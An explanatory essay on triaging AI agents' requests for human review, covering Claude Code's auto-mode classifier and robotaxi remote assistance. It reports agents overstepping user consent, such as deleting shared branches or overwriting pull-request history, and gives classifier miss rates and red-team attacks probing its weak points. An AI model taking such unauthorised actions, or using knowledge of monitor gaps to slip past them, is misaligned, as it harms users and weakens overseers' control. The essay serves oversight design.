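# Sorting AI agents' requests for human review by urgency, consequence and expiry

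## What agents ask of people, and how the requests differ

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps and can act on other systems, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a company's expense software. Most of today's agents run on a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this loop and illustrates it with expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes photographs of receipts and files the expenses one by one. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch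 the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

When an agent pauses for human input, it sends a *request*, meaning any message from an automated system that needs a person to decide, answer or take over. The person who receives it is the *reviewer*. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) build these pauses into the software as checkpoints where execution stops until a person gives permission, clarification or other input.

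One reviewer may get questions from several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a small case in which two coding agents work for the same person. The agent that compiles daily sales figures needs to know which time zone to use for the end of the day. The agent that writes the checkout page needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped, and the wording of their questions doesn't show which matters more or how long either can wait.

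### Why an agent stops

Agents turn to people for five sorts of reason:

- The agent has settled on its next step and needs permission to take it, for instance to pay an invoice or delete a folder.
- It lacks a fact. The fact may sit in somebody's head, like the preferred time zone of a report.
- It has a doubtful observation (a smudged figure on a scan, a shape in a camera image) and needs someone to confirm what is there.
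- It cannot finish the task, or may not, and hands it over.
- It has already done something and reports it. The report counts as a request when the person still has a choice to make, usually whether to keep the result or undo it.

Requests for permission and requests for missing information are easy to confuse because both arrive as questions and stop the work. They need different answers, since a user can grant permission with "yes" but must give specific information to answer a question about time zones. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that treats the two differently. When an agent tries to use a tool that needs the user's consent, the framework freezes the call and sends the user the tool's name, the proposed inputs and the reason. When the agent lacks information, it sends a question instead.

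*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, makes finer distinctions. It separates facts that the agent cannot observe from requirements that the user had in mind but never wrote down. It also has a category for tasks in which knowledge or authority is spread over at least two people, where a question can reach somebody with no power to settle it. Another category covers goals that change midway and leave the old plan partly out of date, which can make a waiting question pointless.

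Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), to clarify a vague request (13 percent) and to ask for missing passwords or access (12 percent). Only 11 percent of stops were for approval before an action, which is probably what most people picture when they hear of human oversight. Claude itself classified the stops. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, so an agent that pays bills would likely stop for a different mix of reasons.

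### Urgency, consequence, expiry and the default on silence

The kind of request tells a reviewer what sort of answer to give. How soon to give it depends on four other properties.

*Urgency* is how fast loss grows while a request waits. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper they first presented in 1999, worked this out for email alerts. They assign each message to one of several classes, and each class $H_i$ has a constant rate of loss $C(H_i)$. Software can only guess at the class from the evidence $E$ in the message, so they weight each rate by its probability:

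$$\text{expected loss from waiting} = (t - t_0)\sum_i C(H_i)\,p(H_i \mid E)$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the message arrives and $t$ is the time somebody reads it. In an invented example, a message that has a one-in-five chance of costing 30 dollars a minute, and otherwise costs 1 dollar a minute, has an urgency of 6.80 dollars a minute.

*Consequence* is how much people lose if the agent does the wrong thing, taking into account whether anyone can undo it. People who run IT services have long separated it from urgency, usually calling it impact. *Impact, urgency, and priority criteria*, a guide from the IT-service software maker BMC, gives the example of an incident with high impact but low urgency because it won't affect the business until the end of the financial year.

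*Expiry* is the moment after which an answer can no longer change the outcome. Horvitz and colleagues observe that once a meeting has passed, many of the options that an email about it offered are gone, and the rate of loss from leaving it unread usually drops. Their constant rate cannot represent this drop and would keep adding losses for a meeting that ended yesterday, which is a good reason to record expiry as a separate property. BMC defines urgency as the time left before a significant impact, which includes part of expiry. This definition works for a broken server but less well for an offer that can be ignored without loss for nine minutes and expires in the tenth.

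The *default on silence* is what the system does if nobody answers before a set time. In *SemaClaw*, the work stays paused until a reply comes. Other systems might cancel the step, go ahead with a best guess, or take a safe fallback action. The default determines the consequences of not answering, so a designer who changes it can make the same question more or less urgent.

Urgency, consequence and expiry vary independently. Deleting an archive next month has serious consequences but is not urgent. A discount that ends in ten minutes expires soon, though little is lost by missing it. An advertising campaign that overspends by 50 dollars a minute is urgent but has effectively no expiry, because an order to stop it is useful for as long as it runs. All three properties can be pictured on a graph that plots the value of a correct answer, relative to letting the default proceed, against the time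 the answer arrives. Consequence is the height of the line, urgency is how steeply it falls, and expiry is the point where it reaches zero.

People are not very good at distinguishing a short deadline from high stakes. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018) examines how people choose between urgent tasks with short windows and important tasks with larger outcomes. The experiment used chores such as typing captchas backwards. Government Executive (2018) reported that participants could do each chore only once and unlocked nothing further, yet the time limit alone made one chore more attractive than another. A countdown next to a trivial request could similarly draw a reviewer away from a serious one, so a screen that shows the deadline should probably show the stakes beside it.

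### Three modes of review, and what each costs

In *synchronous review*, the action waits and the system interrupts the reviewer at once. This keeps the delay short but disrupts the reviewer's other work. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* summarizes earlier experiments: people often forget to return to the first task, and those who do return take longer over it and make more errors. The timing and length of the interruption also matter. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people needed an extra 639 milliseconds to resume when the interruption came before the third step of a task, against 485 before the second step. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people who had been tracking moving dots could identify an average of 2.53 of them after a 30-second interruption, compared with the 2.08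 expected from guessing. A tenth of a second matters little in office work, so these laboratory results are better evidence that badly timed or long interruptions make tasks harder to resume than of how large the effect is in an office.

Agents can take up people's attention before they request anything. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. One participant estimated that a run could last anywhere from five seconds to an hour, and users found it hard to predict whether the agent would need them. Ten often watched the agent work so they could catch errors, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven reported switching to other work and seven to their phones or social media, and those who switched found their attention scattered. One participant regularly missed the end of a run while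 watching for it. Twelve people at one company are too few to show how common these problems are elsewhere. People might feel more comfortable looking away if an agent interrupted them only for known kinds of requests.

A *batched decision* settles several held requests in one sitting or with one answer. Batching causes delay, and the earliest request in the batch waits longest. Requests suit the same batch when they raise the same question, the same reviewer can settle them, none expires before the next sitting, and little is lost while they wait. The overspending campaign is unsuitable because too much would be lost during the wait, even though its request never expires. Requests raise the same question only when they share the facts that decide the answer, not just the wording. Ten requests to delete temporary test files belong together, but an eleventh that would delete customer records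 may look identical on the screen, and a single "yes to all" would approve it too.

Batching ten requests interrupts the reviewer once instead of ten times. Horvitz and colleagues model the benefit by adding up the value of each message and subtracting the disruption caused by a single, somewhat more complicated alert. They warn that this sum can overstate the benefit when messages concern the same matter, since the second tells the reader less than the first. Overlap helps when the requests are for decisions, because the reviewer can read the facts once and use them for every decision. Claude Code's Plan Mode applies batching to a single task. According to Anthropic, the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens, instead of approving dozens of steps one by one.

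An *asynchronous queue* is a list of waiting requests that reviewers take up when they are free. It interrupts nobody, but requests can be neglected because nobody has to look at any particular time. How much this matters depends on how often reviewers check unprompted. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between these checks the inspection interval, and they count an alert as useful only to the extent that it gets a message read sooner than the next check would have.

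Each mode can also fail because of how the reviewer responds. *Habitual approval*, or approval fatigue, means approving requests without examining them after many harmless ones. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. An approval is *stale* if the facts behind it change before the agent acts, as when a manager approves a purchase on Monday and the agent places the order on Thursday at a new price. *Escalation* passes a request to another reviewer when the first lacks the time, knowledge or authority to decide it. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* distinguishes functional escalation, to a team with more expertise, from hierarchical escalation, to management. A reviewer who cannot read a database error needs functional escalation, and one who is not authorized to approve a large refund needs hierarchical escalation.

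### Five everyday requests

The requests in this table are invented, one for each reason to stop.

| Request | Urgency | Consequence | Expiry | Default on silence | Review, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent delete an old mail archive next month? | None | High: there is no other copy | The deletion date | The archive stays | Queue: there is time for a careful look, and silence does no harm |
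| Which time zone should the daily sales report use? | Low | Low: the agent can rerun the report | Tomorrow at eight | The report waits | Batch: three other reports raise the same question, and one manager can answer them all at four o'clock |
| Is the shine on the cellar floor, in a camera image, water? | High | High: flood damage | None while the water runs | Nothing happens | Synchronous: every minute adds to the damage |
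| An airline clerk, after an hour on hold, will speak only to the passenger. Can the passenger take over? | None, then everything at once | Moderate: a seat home tonight | About two minutes | The clerk hangs up | Synchronous: only this person can take the call, and only now |
| The agent has moved forty duplicate photos to the bin. Keep them there or restore them? | None | Low while the bin holds them | In 30 days, when the bin empties | The photos go | Batch: one answer covers all forty, on any day this month |

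Several of these placements depend on what the agent does if nobody answers. The archive request can safely wait in a queue only because the agent keeps the archive unless told otherwise. If the agent deleted it on the set date unless somebody objected, someone would have to review the request before then to save the only copy. The cellar request could also wait if the agent were able to shut the main water valve after two minutes without an answer, since the house would then lose water for an hour instead of risking a flood. It is often sensible to let an eight-dollar discount that ends in ten minutes lapse, because the interruption may well take more than eight dollars' worth of the reviewer's time.

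### Why the agent's confidence does not settle the matter

Under *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, an agent interrupts a person in any of three cases. The first is when the agent's confidence in its next step falls below some threshold. The second is when an action has irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or transferring funds. The third is when the agent has got stuck in a loop or used up its allowance of steps.

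An agent needs more than its confidence to decide when to ask a person for review. Suppose it is 97 percent sure that a folder holds only duplicates, and 60 percent sure which of two chart colours a manager prefers. If it asks only when its confidence is below 90 percent, it will ask the manager about the colour and erase the folder without asking. If rebuilding the folder would cost 50,000 dollars, the expected loss from erasing it is 3 percent of that, or 1,500 dollars, while the wrong colour would take a minute to fix. Confidence measures how likely the agent is to be wrong, but not how serious the error would be or how soon an answer is needed. The agent can be equally unsure about a question that expires at noon and one that stays open until spring.

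Wang and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a mathematical model in which agents can search for a missing fact, ask a person for it, or work on other parts of the job. In the model, whether an agent should ask depends on more than its own uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. The model also assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, the time spent answering, and each period that a task remains unfinished, none of which are included in a confidence score.

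It is unclear how reliable an agent's confidence is. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company adds that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The trigger for irreversible actions does not depend on any of that, and it would fire rarely. In a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents on its models, Anthropic judged 0.8 percent to be irreversible. The trigger would still interrupt people eight times in every thousand actions, including for actions that are usually harmless, such as emailing a customer. This trigger, too, should therefore be combined with an estimate of the possible loss.

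When a trigger fires, the agent in *A2H* sends the person the reason for its request, the context and the input it needs. A reviewer with twelve such messages would know what each agent needed. To choose which to open first, the reviewer would also need to know when each request expires, what happens if no one replies, and some estimate of the harm a wrong answer would do.

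## Permission prompts in coding agents

Programmers spend much of their time changing files and running commands, so a coding agent that needs approval for both must ask very often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Code's original default, which required the user's approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), as deliberately conservative. Every request got synchronous review, whether the command would recompile the project or erase its history.

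Developers who wanted fewer interruptions could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that takes some work to configure, or turn off the checks and accept the risk. On March 24, 2026, Anthropic added auto mode, at first as a preview for Team plan customers. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise customers and people who reach the model through a cloud provider still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions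 started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs, which have nobody at the screen to answer a prompt, still started in the older ask-first mode, now named Manual, as did sessions in organizations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

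### What happens to a command in auto mode

The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, gives a fixed order of steps. Leaving aside some exceptions, it runs as follows:

1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's own permission rules. An "allow" rule lets the action run, a "deny" rule stops it, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets through actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
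3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands and requests to the network.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the action does not run and the agent receives the reason. The agent then looks for another route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

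A permission rule decides a batch of requests in advance, and a broad rule can approve dangerous actions along with harmless ones. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed any command, and another 43 percent whose rules covered interpreters such as Python. An interpreter can run any program, so a rule that allows Python also allows a Python script that deletes customer records. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests.

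Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier decides whether to block an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The engineers removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons at more length before deciding.

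The decision depends on what the action could destroy or expose and whether the user authorized it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

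After a block, the user can approve the action in conversation, but the approval must be specific. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite the history of a shared branch) does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the agent cannot reuse it later for another. Users can also approve blocked actions from a list. Since October 30, according to release notes from Anthropic (2026), users cannot approve an action from that list unless they can read all of it, which they may be unable to do if, for example, the terminal window is too short.

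Every block counts equally toward the limits of three and twenty, so a blocked attempt to delete a production database brings the session no closer to a prompt than a blocked attempt to delete a scratch folder. The danger is limited because neither action runs in the meantime. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. In that case, the right person to ask is someone who can supply that information.

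Auto mode does little to help with the other kinds of request. It encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, though the agent still asks when the user's instructions call for it. An agent that doesn't know which time zone a sales report should use could pick the wrong one without doing anything the classifier would block.

### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic's case for the change is that many users approve permission prompts out of habit, without reading them. It infers this from the 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code. An approval rate alone cannot show this, because if 2 prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.8 percent. Testing whether people read prompts requires showing them some that they should refuse.

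Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The displayed command never ran.

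The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
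| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

A second check by a person would therefore have added little here. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, so requiring every command to pass both the classifier and the tester would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

People did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habitual approval would produce this decline, but other explanations are possible because Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, since around five in six testers approved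 the command even when it appeared early. Some may not have understood the command, or may have assumed it could do no real damage in a test environment.

That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that 13.6 percent describes developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers have more reason to read a command that would erase a year of their work. However, the testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, which would have raised the figure. I expect the figure to be higher for attentive owners, but the study doesn't show how much higher.

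Anthropic also ran this comparison on a product that it sells, and the result depends heavily on which commands were used. The classifier has a long list of actions to block, such as mass deletions and sending secrets elsewhere. If the "clearly dangerous" commands came mostly from those categories, the test favored the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used harder material in a pilot with Anthropic: synthetic attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it protects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test without Anthropic's involvement, which ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier. It found harm in 14.8 percent of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 19.7 percent with no approval step.

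### Wrong blocks, and a worked example

The tester study scored the classifier only on dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's engineers measured wrong blocks separately, on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees' Claude Code sessions. The classifier's quick first pass flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless actions, and after the slower second pass it blocked 0.4 percent.

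The second pass also let more dangerous actions through. The engineers collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent, a range that includes the 11 percent missed in the tester study. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, it treated an instruction to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Only the user knows what such an instruction was meant to allow, so these are good cases for asking the user.

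To see what the rates mean together, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions that would each have raised a prompt, and that 2 of them (an invented figure) are dangerous.

| Per 1,000 prompts, 2 of them dangerous | Person approves each one | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 2 × 0.136 = 0.27 | 2 × 0.89 = 1.78 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| Harmless actions blocked | Up to 30 | 998 × 0.004 = about 4 |

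Under manual review, a person catches about one dangerous action in every 3,700 prompts. Late in a long session, at a catch rate of 5 percent, that would fall to one in every 10,000. Users reject 3 percent of prompts, so they refuse at most 30 harmless actions per 1,000 prompts. Many of those refusals are probably sensible, since a user can reject a safe command because it is the wrong way to do the job.

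The classifier makes 4 wrong blocks for every 1.78 correct ones, so about seven in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable because a wrong block does much less harm than a missed deletion, which can destroy a database. After a wrong block, the agent usually tries something else, and the user may never notice. The figure of 4 is rough because it comes from an earlier version of the classifier and from employees of the company that built it.

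Gusto, a software company, found at least one block in roughly 10 percent of its session transcripts, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but wrong blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless actions to check has about a 10 percent chance of containing a wrong block. Somebody would have to read the blocked commands to know whether the blocks were correct. One Gusto engineer did say that the blocks he saw made sense to him.

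### Single prompts and whole plans

Users reject 3 percent of single permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic offers this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. It does not establish that people decide better when they batch requests, as they do when they approve a plan.

The difference does show that users are willing to say no to the agent. Beyond that it is hard to interpret, partly because a plan gives them more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, that a user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to any one of them, and that one objection is enough to reject the plan. The chance of rejection is then

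$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{16} \approx 0.39$$

which matches the observed rate without any extra attention from the user. Real plans vary in length and their steps are not independent, so this calculation doesn't explain the gap. It shows only that the gap could arise even if people read plans no more closely than prompts.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a single prompt. The button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change, so someone who likes nine-tenths of a plan will press it. Nothing has happened yet at that stage and the plan is easy to correct, whereas single prompts come in the middle of work the user has already agreed to. A plan is also written for a person to read, while a shell command may be eight lines of symbols, as Hightower (2026) points out in *Claude Code*, a favorable reply to the new default.

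Most importantly, nobody knows how many of the rejected plans deserved rejection. The 39 percent is therefore only a refusal rate, whereas the testers' 13.6 percent is a catch rate because every command in that count was dangerous. To find out whether grouping decisions helps, an experiment would have to show the same decisions, including a known number of bad ones, to some people one at a time and to others together.

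Reviewing a plan also catches different problems than reviewing single commands. A user who reads a plan to move a database can notice that it lacks a backup, which no single command would reveal, but can't spot a mistyped folder name in a command the agent hasn't written yet. Claude Code's approval menu allows for this with an option to approve the plan and start work in auto mode, so the user judges the approach and the classifier checks the individual commands.

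### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes on real work from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested.

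These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the comparison between modes would extend to all sessions only if the monitoring flagged both modes alike. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 6 in each end in serious harm. If the monitoring catches all 12 but flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the harmful share is 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions. These match the published figures, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. The monitoring might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because those sessions tend to run longer. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing how many sessions ran in each mode and how many it flagged.

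Users also chose the mode themselves in those months, before the default changed. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that when a session touches production systems, he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand. If other people do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a production database, however carefully people review them. The 6.3 percent would then partly reflect which sessions people choose to approve manually. But longer sessions give an agent more time to do harm, which should make auto mode look worse. The comparison fits Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer, but I give it much less weight than the tester study, where people and the classifier at least judged the same commands.

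### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users were moving away from approving actions one at a time before auto mode existed. Anthropic's February study of how people supervise agents found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that the product's settings steer new users towards approvals, which may account for some of the difference.

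Interruptions are a doubtful measure of safety, however. People most often interrupted to give the agent technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are paying some attention, but they may not notice a dangerous command in time. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but badly for a deletion that takes one second, because the deletion is done before most people have finished reading the line.

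Auto mode makes continuous watching even less likely. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests to review. Working this way, he reviews the work after it is done, which is reasonable for unmerged code but would be useless for an email the agent had already sent.

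### What should still go to a person

The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that Claude Code's auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The software firm makandra argues in *Auto Mode in Claude Code* that a classifier cannot be as safe as a person who inspects every request thoroughly, though people are slow at this and tend to approve requests without checking them.

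Anthropic largely agrees about the limits. It still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its engineers call auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. Its customers make similar exceptions, for Kunsman's production systems and for messages to other people. Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's code, and reads each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Mistakes in these cases reach customers or colleagues and are difficult or impossible to undo. Anthropic chose customers who like the product, so their accounts show how satisfied users sort their work, not how often the sorting fails.

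This advice is hard to reconcile with the tester study. If people catch only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, sending them the most dangerous ones seems a poor idea. Showing fewer prompts would help only somewhat, since testers caught just 17 percent even early in a session. The reviewer needs a reason to treat the request differently from the hundreds before it, and enough information to judge it. Unlike a user who gets the same command as the sixty-first prompt of the afternoon, Kunsman has both when he opens a session on production systems, because he knows what is at stake and has set aside time to check. An "ask" rule can ensure that a production change always reaches a person, but the classifier should still check it, and the prompt should show what the command would change and whether anyone could restore it.

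## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for confirmation

A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, may be stopped in a traffic lane while it waits for an answer, whereas a coding agent that waits usually just leaves work unfinished. Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote staff to answer the vehicles' questions, and in February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how they do it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likened the people who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Ryan McNamara, head of operations at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. Dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's remote assistants deal with a car only when it sends a question, typically for a few seconds.

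### From the car's question to an answer

Waymo's driving software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. According to McNamara, the system matches the request with a free assistant who has passed a certification test for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, and others call for a path around an obstacle. The assistant reviews the scene, answers, and returns to a common pool to wait for a request from any other car. On average, the car gets an answer within "a matter of seconds."

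The answer is only advice, because the software keeps control of steering and braking and can delay or reject a path that an assistant suggests. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Waymo's assistants cannot drive the car, but if it has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to creep out of the lane at 2 miles per hour. Waymo had used this only in training. Tesla, by contrast, allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

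Collisions and other emergencies go to the Event Response Team, Waymo's most experienced remote assistants, all of whom work in the United States. They deal with the police and the passenger, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. For example, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The child reported minor injuries.

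### When nobody answers

McNamara's letter says the car itself resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers, which would make delays seem unimportant. He gives no figure, and Waymo keeps its request rates confidential, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. It is plausible, because many of the questions probably expire quickly. For example, a delivery van blocking the lane may drive off while the assistant is still looking at it. If the car withdraws such questions promptly, they take up little staff time.

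Even if the claim is true, it describes the average request, and delays cause harm when the car cannot resolve a request itself. Waymo (2026) describes one such type of request in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks an assistant to confirm that it can cross safely and waits for an answer.

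Most of the companies that replied to Markey said that when remote staff don't answer, their vehicles default to some form of safe stop, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. An Aurora truck should then carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. A car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, comes to a controlled stop before it asks, and stays there if remote staff cannot solve the problem. Motional may then send someone in person. Waymo's cars can keep driving to a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. After a collision, they are designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms that it happened.

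A lost connection is easier to plan for than a working connection to remote staff who are all busy. When the staff are busy, the car has no fault to detect and an answer could arrive at any moment, so it may wait in a place where it would never otherwise park. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who has worked on the standard definitions of automated driving, questions whether such a pause should count as a safe stop. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Waymo classifies its cars as level 4, meaning that they handle their own failures without relying on a person to take over.

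The harm from stopping depends on where the car stops and what is behind it. A car at the curb can wait an hour for an answer and inconvenience only its passenger, while a car in an intersection obstructs other traffic within seconds. A single default will therefore be too cautious in one case or cause too much harm in the other.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's filing gives the following times, most of them approximate:

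- **12:00 p.m.** Traffic signals began to go dark. For the first few hours, Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **3:00 p.m.** Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- **5:00 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections.
- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

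The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post Waymo published three days later. Waymo acknowledged in the post that the spike in requests created a backlog, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, three or more of Waymo's cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews heading to two fires, one of them at the substation. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a city supervisor who described fire trucks and city buses stuck behind the cars.

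Emergency workers also had trouble reaching anyone who could move the robotaxis. San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

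Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both the hotline and the cars. Thousands of routine questions about traffic lights could delay a call about an ambulance. Staff who answer only the hotline would prevent this, although they would have little to do on most days. Starting July 1, 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, which makes dedicated hotline staff hard to avoid.

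Waymo reported in its filing that the 829 vehicles that spent time in the blackout area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA and KQED both say that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that number counts stops, and one car can stop several times. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, because the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers. In more than 96 percent of cases, the car drove on by itself.

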